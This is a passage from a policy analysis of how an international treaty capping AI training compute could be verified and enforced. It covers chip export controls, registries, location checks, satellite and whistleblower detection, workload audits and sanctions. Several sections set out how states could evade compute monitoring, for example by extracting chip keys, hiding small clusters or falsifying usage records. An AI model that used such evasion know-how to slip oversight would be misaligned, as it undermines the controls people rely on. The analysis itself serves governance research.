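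Memory may be a tighter constraint than processors. Each 910C needs eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, so 600,000 chips need 4.8 million stacks. The United States banned sales of this memory to China in December 2024, after Huawei had stockpiled foreign supplies. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that CXMT, China's leading maker of this kind of memory, could produce about two million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 chips. Huawei has announced memory of its own design, but the first version is much slower than the memory Nvidia uses.

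The result is visible in China's data centres. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity but is short of chips, and Huawei's best chips use more energy for the same work.

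Chinese developers can still do a lot with Huawei's Ascend chips. TechNode reported in December 2026 that, according to DeepSeek, the Ascend 950 already handles substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. Training is harder to move to new hardware than serving users is. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Ascend chips, run into repeated technical problems and returned to Nvidia chips for the training. But when Huawei chips take over serving users, they free Nvidia chips for training, so even a chip that only runs models weakens the controls.

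### Did the controls slow China or speed it up?

The evidence that US export controls slowed China is fairly strong. China has bought about 10% of the AI compute sold since 2022, even though it has the world's second-largest economy and several rich technology companies. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who had little reason to make US policy look effective, said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

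Nvidia and others reply that the export controls created Nvidia's competitors. Chinese companies that would have bought from Nvidia had to buy from Huawei, which gave Huawei income and thousands of engineers to find faults in its products. In May 2024 the Chinese government set up a third national chip fund of 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate that America does best when the world builds its AI on American technology. By this argument, China would have more to lose from being cut off if it still relied on Nvidia.

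China was trying to make its own chips long before the US export controls of October 2022. It set up its first national chip fund in 2014. In July 2022, three months before the controls began, analysts found that SMIC had made a processor with 7-nanometre features, the generation used for Huawei's later AI chips. The controls probably sped up China's effort, since they left Chinese buyers no better choice, but they also denied SMIC the machines it most needed. The second effect looks larger so far, because Huawei's growth has replaced only a small part of what China could otherwise have bought.

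The controls have held back China's supply of chips much more than its models, which Scher and colleagues estimate are only about six months behind. Better algorithms, rented chips and training on the answers of American models explain some of the difference. This gives an agency reason to doubt that limiting chip supply alone would do much to slow the development of the most capable models.

The controls may also have made a later treaty harder to enforce. After four years of them, China's government has strong reason to fund a supply chain that nobody else can cut off, and it would probably keep that supply chain as insurance even if it signed a treaty.

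### How long the chokepoints are likely to last

EUV lithography will probably remain a chokepoint the longest. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype that produces EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. ASML needed about 18 years to get from its first prototype to machines that factories could use in volume. China should be quicker because it knows that the method works and can study ASML's machines, but it has to replace ASML's suppliers of mirrors and lasers. Large-scale production seems unlikely before the early 2030s, and the mid-2030s more likely. AI that speeds up engineering could shorten development times, for China as well as for ASML.

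Memory will probably stop limiting China's chip production sooner. CXMT is perhaps three or four years behind the South Korean leaders and does not need EUV machines to make useful products. If it caught up by 2029, Huawei could make far more chips with SMIC's existing methods. They would cost more, but the Chinese government might be glad to pay. The MATCH Act would slow this down by making it harder to get new machines and repair old ones.

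Other countries would depend on the suppliers for longer than China would. Brazil and Saudi Arabia have no realistic way to make advanced AI chips themselves, so the suppliers could keep setting terms for them after China no longer needed the suppliers' chips. That leverage would weaken once Huawei had enough chips to export, because countries the suppliers refused could buy from China.

These dates all apply to limits near the frontier. The chokepoints can no longer stop China from breaking a limit as low as MIRI's, and only inspectors inside the country could. If Colossus 2 is at least as large as the biggest data centre of May 2026, Huawei's site at Horinger has more than 50,000 H100-equivalents and could exceed the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 13 hours.

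At higher limits, the suppliers still have something to offer that China badly wants, and probably will for another five to ten years. That offer loses value as China's own factories improve, which gives Beijing a reason to delay signing.

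## Can hidden chips and forbidden training be found?

If China signed an agreement, inspectors would still have to find its chips and work out what they were being used for. They would have to do the same in the United States, which has far more chips. Koopmanschap and Barten divide this work into three problems: ensuring that all new chips go from the factory to a monitored facility, finding the chips that already exist (including any that owners haven't declared), and preventing the use of chips in monitored facilities for forbidden work.

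Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for existing chips to fail first as the computing power needed for a breach shrinks. Inspectors can find new chips by watching the factory and check monitored chips in person, but they have to search for hidden chips, and a small group of chips leaves few traces.

How small a group matters depends on the limit. Suppose an H100 does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of its top speed. Then:

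time in seconds = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × 4 × 10¹⁴)

| H100s | Time to reach 10²² FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | 5,000 years |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | 8 years |
| 1,000,000 | 25 seconds | 42 minutes | 29 days |

MIRI's draft requires approval for training above 10²² FLOP and bans it above 10²⁴, while two of the other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set their ban at 10²⁷. Sixteen H100s, the largest group that MIRI would leave unmonitored, would need about five years to reach MIRI's 10²⁴ limit at a realistic speed, or two years at full speed.

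### Keeping new chips in the system

A chip registry would track each chip from manufacture to destruction, recording its serial number, its owner and the building it is in. Ansari rates a registry as "near-term", meaning it needs engineering work but no fundamental research.

The registry gets harder to keep accurate once the chips are sold, because some pass through distributors and small resellers around the world. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, compare checks that the United States could introduce within about a year. They rate tracing chips through invoices and shipping papers as the least effective way to locate them, because people can forge these papers.

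Inspections are much better, and Scher and Thiergart think they could begin immediately. Inspectors would compare serial numbers with the registry and test that the machines work. They would not need to check every chip. If a fraction f of the chips is missing and inspectors ask to see k chips at random, then:

chance of noticing = 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If an owner has secretly sold 5% of 10,000 chips, inspectors who ask to see 59 chips chosen at random have a 95% chance of picking at least one that is gone. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a version that needs no visit, in which the owner must send back a few randomly chosen chips at short notice. They expect this method to be highly effective, though nobody uses it for export controls yet. They are less confident in video tours, which an owner could stage or fake with AI.

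Between visits, a chip could report roughly where it is. A trusted server sends the chip an unpredictable question, and the chip signs its answer with a secret key stored inside it. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a maximum distance:

maximum distance = 300,000 km per second × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,500 km away and cannot be in Shanghai. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years, a tiny fraction of the price of the chips. But these checks reveal little about a chip while it is in a warehouse or on a ship.

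Location checks also depend on the chip's secret key. A well-equipped attacker who had the chip might extract the key and use it to answer the checks from somewhere else. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, tried to identify chips by tiny manufacturing differences instead of a key. On 24 of Nvidia's H200s, their test picked the right chip 98.8% of the time from one reading, and every time when they used the better of two readings.

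That is a good result for a very small trial, but the method is not ready. Each reading takes about 2.9 seconds. A 1% variation in that time would be 29 milliseconds, long enough for light to travel more than 4,000 km and back. The timing would have to be extremely consistent for the test to reveal where a chip was. Tee and Happel also have not yet shown that the readings stay the same as a chip ages or changes temperature.

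Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could already solve the problem of new chips. A lower limit on training would make small thefts more useful, but a system that tracks each chip individually would still work. But they consider only technical feasibility, not commercial or legal obstacles, and the smuggling of the past four years suggests that those obstacles are serious.

### Finding the chips that already exist

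A perfect registry of new chips would still miss those sold before it began. Koopmanschap and Barten start from Epoch AI's estimate that the world's frontier AI chips are equivalent to 20.2 million H100s, though they call these H100-equivalents "chips". Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that owned them, but the data centres it had identified held only about 15% of the total.

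The 15% figure is out of date. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's AI compute on 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Epoch AI roughly tripled its coverage in a year using mainly public sources, and now lists 96 sites. A government with legal powers and spies should do better, although most of these sites' owners were not trying to hide them. Epoch AI also acknowledges that the many data centres below 100 megawatts (MW) could add up to a lot of computing power.

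Knowing who owns a chip is less useful than knowing where it is. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* does not show where chips are, and companies often build data centres abroad. Of the 4.5 million H100-equivalents without a named owner, about 1.1 million belong to Chinese customers as a group, and the other 3.4 million belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown buyers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) also excludes smuggled chips from its count.

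Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million H100-equivalents to remain unaccounted for after further tracing. That is 5% of the total, and enough for 1,000 clusters of 1,000 H100-equivalents, each able to break MIRI's ban in a month.

Satellites can find large data centers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite imagery as one tool among several, since permits and company statements aren't enough evidence on their own. The most useful clue is cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 MW and needs far more cooling than an ordinary building of its size. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a hotel's, and 100 fit in a shipping container.

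Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably find sites above about 10 MW and may fail below that. They rely on a single study, in which software recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below. Intelligence agencies may be able to find sites below 10 MW. But Epoch AI has trouble even with some big buildings, such as Amazon's standard design, which can hold tens of thousands of chips with no obvious cooling fans outside.

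Sites will also be able to fit more computing power under the 10 MW line as chips improve. If new chips did twice as much work per watt, a site with 20,000 H100-equivalents could stay below it.

Whether satellites are good enough depends on what the agreement forbids. A lone hidden site of 10,000 H100s would need eight years to complete a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, so an agreement that bans runs of that size could rely heavily on satellites. A site a tenth as large could break MIRI's lower limit within a month, and satellites might never detect it. MIRI's limit would prevent more of the dangerous training if everyone obeyed it, but it is much harder to check.

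Electricity records are of limited help. An electricity company can see that a customer draws a steady 10 megawatts, but factories, large hospitals and cryptocurrency mines do that too. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide were above that size. A site with 100 H100-equivalents draws about 100 kilowatts, as do millions of ordinary American businesses.

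All this assumes that nobody is hiding anything. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out a government hiding a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think hiding one at the upper end of that range would be difficult.

If a government is determined to hide chips or training, people may be better sources of evidence than satellites. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) recommend whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work, none of which needs new technology. These methods work better when more people know the secret. Suppose each person who knows about a project has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them reports it that year is 87% with 200 people and 10% with ten. The smallest projects, which are also the hardest to spot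 by satellite, are therefore the least likely to be reported.

Governments could improve those odds by offering rewards and protection. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An informer in a dictatorship would probably care more about asylum for the whole family than about money.

The search would be hardest when the agreement began. If governments kept all new chips inside the system, hidden stocks would shrink as chips failed and could not be replaced. That is a strong reason to start a registry before anyone agrees on a limit, because inspectors may later have to look for any chip sold before the registry exists.

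### Checking what monitored chips are doing

Koopmanschap and Barten think the problem of misuse can be solved, mainly because inspectors could fall back on the rule in MIRI's draft and have doubtful chips switched off. But switching off a data centre also cuts off the businesses that depend on it, so governments would be much more willing to sign if inspectors could recognise permitted work and let it continue.

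The simplest approach is to keep accounts of chip use. One chip running for an hour is a chip-hour, and a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 700,000 of them at the speed assumed above. A site with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If its owner can show that permitted work used more than about 90% of them, too few remain for a forbidden run. A site with 100,000 H100s would have to account for about 99%, so the largest data centres need the most accurate records.

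Cloud companies already record who uses which chips and for how long, because they charge for it. A chip owner could still record training as other work. Inspectors could check by rerunning randomly chosen pieces of the recorded work. If the owner claimed that certain chips had spent an hour answering customers' questions, the owner should have those answers, and the same model should give matching answers to the same questions.

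The sampling formula applies here too. To hide a forbidden run at the site with 10,000 H100s, an owner would have to falsify about 10% of the month's records. If the records divide the work into equal pieces, inspectors would need to re-run 29 pieces to have a 95% chance of picking a false one. At the larger site, only 1% would be false, and inspectors would need to re-run 299 pieces for the same chance.

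These numbers are right only if a re-run always exposes a false record, which nobody can yet guarantee. *SciCheck* (2026) explains that training is hard to check because two valid runs of the same procedure produce different models when they start from different random points. Inspectors can ask the developer to save copies of the model during training, then repeat short stretches between those copies. They still have to decide how much difference to tolerate, since they would wrongly accuse honest developers if the limit were too strict and miss some cheating if it were too loose.

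The re-running would also have to be done in a data centre that both the American and Chinese governments trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Neither OpenAI nor DeepSeek would want its models on the other country's computers.

Another approach is to infer what a data centre is computing from outside, without seeing the model or the data. Ansari reports that software identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, using measurements such as power use and network traffic. At that accuracy, it would mislabel about 50 jobs a day at a data centre that ran 1,000. Nobody has systematically tested how well the software works when the data centre's owner is trying to fool it.

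Inspectors could also restrict the connections between chips. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and a very slow link to the outside. The slow link can carry text to and from users, but not the much larger volume of data that chips normally exchange during training. This would work well against very large training runs, but 128 H100s could reach the threshold for MIRI's ban by themselves in about seven and a half months, so the groups would have to be smaller under that agreement. Newer training methods that need less communication between chips would weaken the restriction further.

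The most thorough approach is to build the monitoring into the hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a secure second processor beside each AI chip. This processor would issue "receipts" that show what data the chip processed and how, so an inspector could check a claim about a model without seeing the model. Some details remain unsolved, including how to prevent people from bringing in extra computation disguised as training data.

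### How soon the methods could be ready

The methods that work today mostly require people to enter buildings. Those that would intrude less need years of development.

| Method | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspections | Now | Expensive, and limited to sites that inspectors know about |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Now | Small, loyal teams may keep a secret |
| Chip registry | Near-term | Existing chips may be missing from it |
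| Location checks by signal delay | About a year | An attacker might extract the chip's key |
| Workload records | Partly now, from cloud billing data | Owners can misdescribe the work |
| Re-running declared training | Needs research | Both sides must trust the same data centre |
| Monitoring built into chips | 18 months to 4 years of research, then 4 years to deploy | Older chips don't have it |

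If chip companies started now, hardware with built-in monitoring would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034, according to an estimate that Ansari's April 2026 survey takes from earlier work by other researchers. The UN Scientific Advisory Board found expert estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". Scher and Thiergart are fairly hopeful about devices that owners could add to existing chips, and think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years.

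The hardware does not have to be unbreakable, since it would be enough for tampering to leave marks that inspectors could find later. Ansari argues that a state with a good laboratory could defeat the protection on a single chip, but that doing the same to thousands would cost too much. A more serious danger is a secret flaw that somebody introduces at the design stage or in the factory, because every chip in the production run would have it. China would worry about this with chips designed by an American company.

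Baker and colleagues are optimistic that states could eventually combine six largely independent kinds of check, three technical and three based on people, so that anyone cheating would have to defeat all six. But they consider only large-scale computing, defined as thousands of chips running for several months. Three thousand H100s running for three months would do about nine times as much calculation as MIRI's ban allows. Their optimism therefore supports a high limit much better than a low one.

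### How fixed limits wear away

A limit could stop serving its purpose after a few years even if inspectors enforced it perfectly. The table follows a model that needs 10²⁴ FLOP at the start, and assumes that the computation needed for a given level of ability keeps falling to a third of its previous level each year.

| Years after the agreement | FLOP needed for the same ability | Time on 16 H100s | H100s needed to do it in about a month |
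|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 5 years | 1,000 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 7 months | 110 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 3 weeks | 12 |
| 6 | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 2.5 days | 2 |

After four years, a group of chips small enough to escape monitoring could do in three weeks what would have taken it five years at the start. Even on the faster estimate, built-in monitoring would not yet be widespread by then. A higher limit would last longer but weaken in the same way. After four years, 10,000 H100s could take about 36 days to match a model that once needed 10²⁷ FLOP, and satellites alone would no longer be enough to protect that limit either.

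Better chips add to the problem. Eight of Nvidia's B200s, which fit in one server, already exceed MIRI's 16-chip limit. MIRI's *Summary* of the research on verification says that most ordinary processors and home graphics chips are too weak to need monitoring for now, but that states will eventually have to widen the definition of an AI chip.

Developers can also get more from a model without a large training run, and Ansari lists several ways to do this that existing thresholds handle badly. A developer can train a small model on a large model's answers, and the small one may come close to the large one's ability at a fraction of the cost. Adapting an existing model typically takes less than 1% of the computation used to train it originally. A model can also often solve harder problems if it uses more computation on each answer, which does not count towards a training limit.

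An agency could lower its limits every year to keep up with better algorithms, but each reduction would cover more owners and require inspectors to find smaller groups of chips. The alternative is to slow the improvement of algorithms, which MIRI's draft tries to do by restricting research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with such restrictions, including whistleblower rewards, resident auditors and AI tools that review a company's code.

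Chip controls would do little to enforce a ban on developing new AI techniques. Scher cites a study of the new techniques behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents for about half of them. Eight is half the number MIRI would let anyone keep unmonitored, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters that small.

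Scher has some grounds for hope. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret team would eventually need more chips to find out which of its ideas worked at scale. Most researchers would also probably stop if the work became a crime. Scher informally guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. Nobody knows whether progress would slow by the same proportion, but if it did, the figures in the table would take decades to reach instead of years.

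The estimate also depends on people doing the research. AI companies are trying to automate it, and Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of it, perhaps all, by the time an agreement takes effect. A team with fewer people would have fewer potential whistleblowers, and copies of an AI model are harder to find than human experts. But governments could monitor AI systems more closely than people, since that would raise fewer legal and moral objections.

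## Would a powerful state be punished for breaking the agreement?

Inspectors may find a forbidden data centre and still be unable to close it. Fred Iklé, a RAND analyst who later ran the US government's arms control agency, wrote about this problem in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960). He argued that the risk of detection may not deter a government unless it also fears that the consequences will outweigh its gains.

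### How large a penalty must be

A government that weighs only costs and benefits will comply if:

chance of detection × chance of punishment once detected × penalty > gain from cheating

Suppose that cheating would be worth 100 to a government, in whatever units it cares about.

| Chance of detection | Chance of punishment once detected | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100% | 167 |
| 60% | 30% | 556 |
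| 90% | 30% | 370 |
| 100% | 30% | 333 |

Suppose a state would gain 100 by breaking the agreement, and inspectors have a 60% chance of catching it. If punishment is certain once the state is caught, a penalty of about 167 is enough to deter it. If a friendly government can often veto the punishment, so that the chance of punishment after detection falls to 30%, the penalty must be about 556. Even perfect inspections would lower that only to 333, so it would be a mistake for the agency to spend all its money on detection.

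The loss of future cooperation is also a penalty. Economists study this as a repeated game, in which the same players meet again and can respond to what happened last time. Suppose a government gets C each year while both sides comply, T in a year when it alone cheats, and P each year after the agreement collapses. T is the largest of the three and P the smallest. If δ is how much the government values next year's result compared with this year's, it does better by complying when:

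δ ≥ (T − C) ÷ (T − P)

With T = 5, C = 3 and P = 1, δ must be at least 0.5, so a government will comply if it values next year at least half as much as this one. If its rival needs two years to notice the cheating, δ must be at least 0.71. If the rival needs four years, δ must be at least 0.84.

This assumes that the cheater's advantage disappears when the agreement collapses, which is roughly true in an ordinary trade dispute. A government that breaks the rules by subsidising its steelmakers gains some sales, then loses them when other countries raise tariffs. A lead in AI might last much longer. An essay in Lawfare, which itself argues against racing, describes the possible prize as "absolute, unassailable military dominance". Suppose the lead were worth 4 a year forever. The cheater would get 5 in the first year and 4 in every later year, while complying would bring only 3 a year, so cheating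 would be the better choice however much the government valued the future.

The threat needed to deter a government from cheating depends partly on how much it fears AI. Scher and colleagues call the incentive to cheat illusory, because they expect a race to superintelligence to end badly for everyone, including the winner. A government that agreed with them would need hardly any threat of punishment to comply. The hardest government to deter would be one that trusted its own engineers to control whatever they built.

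### How earlier breaches ended

Earlier agreements give some idea of how often punishment follows detection, and whether it works.

| State and agreement | Breach | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, Non-Proliferation Treaty | Apparently hid plutonium, then left and tested bombs | A deal to freeze its programme, then UN sanctions from 2006 | About 60 warheads by 2026 |
| Iran, Non-Proliferation Treaty | Used undeclared uranium to test enrichment machines | UN sanctions, a deal in 2015, air strikes in 2025 and 2026 | Badly damaged plants that inspectors cannot enter |
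| Syria, Chemical Weapons Convention | Used chlorine and sarin after joining | Western missile strikes in 2017 and 2018, loss of its vote in 2021 | Repeated attacks until at least 2018 |
| Russia, INF Treaty | Tested a banned missile | American accusation in 2014, American withdrawal in 2019 | The treaty ended |
| Russia, Montreal Protocol | Missed the 1996 deadline to stop making ozone-damaging chemicals | Foreign money to close plants, limits on exports | Production stopped in 2000 |

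North Korea shows how slow punishment can be. According to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*, inspectors noticed in 1992 that the country's nuclear waste did not match the plutonium it had declared. North Korea refused a special inspection, and the agency's board referred the case to the Security Council on 1 April 1993. The Council "called upon" North Korea to comply, a phrase governments usually read as creating no legal obligation (Mutalov, *UN Security Council's Waning Role in Addressing Nuclear Nonproliferation*, 2025). The Council first imposed sanctions under its enforcement powers in October 2006, five days after North Korea's first nuclear test and more than thirteen years after the referral.

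A bargain with North Korea achieved more in the meantime. From 1994 to 2002, the country froze its plutonium plant under inspection in return for fuel oil and a promise of new reactors. But it also started a secret uranium programme during those years, so the bargain limited only the activities that inspectors were watching.

In 2017, the UN Security Council banned all coal exports from North Korea, which had earned $1.2 billion from them the year before, or 40% of its export revenue. Yet SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) estimates that North Korea may have assembled about 60 warheads and has material for at least 30 more. If a poor and isolated country could endure such severe sanctions, the United States or China probably could too.

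In Syria, the threat of force at first achieved more than the later use of force. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, when American air strikes looked likely after a sarin attack near Damascus. It handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals but kept some of its chemical weapons capability. Missile strikes came later, but the government stayed in power until rebels overthrew it in December 2024.

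### The Security Council veto

The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France can each veto UN Security Council sanctions, even sanctions against themselves. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on sanctions or force. If the United States or China broke a chip agreement, the chance of punishment through the Council would therefore be close to zero.

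The veto can also protect a permanent member's allies. In 2003, China and Russia blocked a Security Council statement on North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to the Acronym Institute, so North Korea did not receive even a formal rebuke. In 2022 North Korea tested about 90 missiles, and the two countries vetoed tighter limits on its oil imports.

In March 2024 Russia went further and vetoed the renewal of the panel of experts that monitored compliance with the sanctions. Thirteen members voted to keep the panel and China abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Extend Mandate for Expert Panel Assisting Sanctions Committee*. The American representative said the panel had begun to report Russia's own violations. South Korea's representative compared the veto to "destroying a CCTV to avoid being caught red-handed". In 2017 Russia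 had similarly ended the mandate of the investigators who had blamed the Syrian government for gas attacks. If the Council had to renew the mandate of an agency's inspectors regularly, the agency could lose them just when they found something important.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran partly solved this problem with a procedure known as snapback. Any of the main participants could report a serious breach, and the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could therefore use its veto to restore the sanctions but not to block them. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. But Russia and China refused to recognise them, and sanctions have little effect if the target's main trading partners ignore them.

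A chip agreement could likewise stop deliveries automatically after a breach unless the members voted to resume them. But automatic penalties put pressure on whoever decides whether a breach has occurred. Mutalov describes how the IAEA's board avoided the word "non-compliance" in February 1993, despite strong evidence against North Korea, because the word would have forced a referral to the Council. The agency's head was similarly careful about Iran between 2003 and 2006. Chip inspectors might also hesitate to report a breach if they knew the report would cut off a country's supply.

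MIRI's draft avoids the Security Council, but the United States and China could presumably veto rulings against themselves in its Executive Council. However, Article XII lets any party act on "credible evidence" without waiting for a ruling from the Executive Council, which reviews the action afterwards. In practice, the United States and China would each decide whether to punish the other.

Even without a veto, other governments may not want to help punish a violation. Roberts observes in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question* (2001) that Middle Eastern countries showed little interest in restoring North Korea's compliance, and East Asian countries showed little interest in restoring Iraq's, because those violations did not threaten them. A dangerous AI project would threaten every country if MIRI is right, but a government that doubted the danger would have little reason to sacrifice its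 trade with China.

Allies may also doubt the accuser. Roberts recalls that the United States bombed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan in 1998 and then failed to persuade critics that the factory had made weapons. Roberts also suspects that some governments find it easier to argue about American evidence than to act on it. This is a good reason to let an international agency publish the findings, even if it can't punish anyone.

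### Where trade penalties worked

The Montreal Protocol has a much better record. Its parties had to stop importing ozone-damaging chemicals from non-parties in 1990 and exporting to them in 1993. A country that stayed out would lose suppliers and customers, and the loss grew as more countries joined. South Korea, which exported refrigerators and cars, joined in 1992. By 2009 every UN member had joined.

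The Montreal Protocol has also restrained large states. Russia stopped producing CFCs after other countries offered money and restricted its exports. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, were rising, and they traced much of the increase to eastern China. Beijing cracked down on the factories responsible without other countries having to impose sanctions, and emissions soon fell again.

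These cases are encouraging, but the gain from cheating was small. The chemicals had affordable substitutes, and private firms apparently used the CFC-11 in insulating foam to save money. The Chinese government had little reason to protect those firms, but it would have a much better reason to protect a secret AI project it had ordered itself. The Montreal Protocol is good evidence that trade penalties can bring reluctant countries into an agreement and help governments control their own companies, but weak evidence that they can stop a great power from seeking military dominance.

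### Which penalties would hurt whom

The available penalties differ a lot in how they would affect the two leading countries and everybody else.

| Penalty | United States | China | Smaller state that imports its chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing new chips | Serious over time, but Taiwan might not dare | Weak, because China already gets few | Strong |
| Refusing parts and repairs for chipmaking machines | Serious, but America could retaliate | Moderate, and slow | Little effect if it has no chip factories |
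| Economic sanctions | Weak | Costly for both sides | Often severe, but not always enough |
| Shutting monitored data centres | Works only if America cannot override it | Works only if China cannot override it | Strong if the data centres are abroad |
| Military force | Not believable | Not believable | Possible, but could end inspections |

Refusing to sell the violator new chips would take effect slowly, because it would keep the chips it already has. With a million H100s, it could finish a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 29 days, and an embargo that began when the run did would have had almost no effect by then. An embargo would be much more useful against a programme that needed several years and several generations of chips.

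Suppliers cannot threaten to withhold chips from China that they already refuse to sell it. They would first have to give China better access, perhaps in return for inspections, and then threaten to end it. Renting out computing power would suit this purpose better than selling chips, because a data-centre owner in Malaysia can cut off a Chinese customer within minutes, while chips in Shanghai would keep working.

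**Refusing parts and repairs** would work on countries that make chips. SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, still relies on foreign machines, and without maintenance more of its chips would fail. That would reduce Huawei's output over months or years, but would not affect the chips China already had. The United States would suffer more from losing Dutch and Japanese supplies because it has more advanced factories, but it could retaliate by withholding the American-made light sources in ASML's machines.

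**Economic sanctions** between the United States and China would probably hurt both too much to last. In April 2025 the United States raised its new tariffs on Chinese goods to 145%, and China raised its own to 125% and restricted exports of rare earths. They agreed on a truce in mid-May. The sanctions on Russia after its 2022 invasion of Ukraine lasted much longer and included freezing about $300 billion of its reserves, yet Russia kept fighting. A government that believed AI would decide the balance of power would probably accept losses on that scale.

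**Shutting monitored data centres** is the only peaceful penalty on the list that could stop a training run already under way. But foreign inspectors in Texas or Inner Mongolia could not keep a building closed if the local police told them to leave. The mutual off-switches that Scher and colleagues suggest would solve this if neither side could remove them. In a crisis over Taiwan, however, each government might shut down the other's chips first, for fear of losing its own. Requiring a third party's approval would make abuse less likely, but it would also bring back the veto, because the third party could refuse.

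MIRI's draft keeps military force as a last resort and lists cyberattacks, seizure of chips and strikes on data centres. Parties would agree not to treat a measured strike as a provocation. A nuclear-armed government is unlikely to keep that promise when its own territory is attacked, and the same doubt weakens deterrence by sabotage. The threat is more believable against a country without nuclear weapons.

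An agency may lose track of what it monitors after such an attack, as the IAEA did in Iran. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the strikes of June 2025 destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's enrichment plants except a newly declared one at Isfahan, which inspectors have never seen. Iran has since kept the IAEA out of every bombed site, and the agency no longer knows how much enriched uranium there is or where it is. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that the agency's last estimate, 440.9 kg, dates from the day the strikes began.

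The United States and three European countries accused Iran of "stonewalling" in November 2026 (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). Iran's ambassador replied that the attackers had caused the disruption and were blaming the victim, according to the Iranian state outlet Press TV (2026, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*). Whoever is right, the attack delayed the nuclear programme but left outsiders knowing much less about it. A strike on a chip cluster could have the same result, since the surviving chips would be easier to move than the building.

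### Threatening to resume

Supporters of an agreement between the United States and China argue, with good reason, that the two countries do not need a court or a police force, because each can threaten to resume its own AI development if the other cheats. Nobody can veto that response, and it does not require attacking a nuclear power. American and Soviet arms control relied on the same kind of threat for decades.

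The threat of losing a future agreement has sometimes made a great power back down. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk that broke the 1972 treaty on missile defences. The United States refused to conclude a new treaty on strategic weapons until the radar was gone. The Soviet government, which had more to gain from the new treaty than from the radar, admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the site.

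The INF Treaty was less successful. When the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile, an article in The National Interest (2014) argued that the United States should stay in the treaty and get better at tracking such missiles, so that Russia would gain little from cheating. Russia kept the missile, even after the United States withdrew five years later. Withdrawal freed the United States from the treaty's limits, and as Defense One's *What Happens After the INF Treaty?* (2019) notes, it tested a missile of its own that the treaty had banned.

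Iklé foresaw this weakness. If the only penalty is a return to the situation before the agreement, a cheater risks little and may end up ahead. Roberts quotes Iklé's summary of the cheater's view: "heads you lose, tails we're even". Iklé wanted the injured country to build up its forces beyond their old level, so that cheating would leave the violator worse off. With AI, that would mean racing faster than before, which is what the agreement was supposed to prevent.

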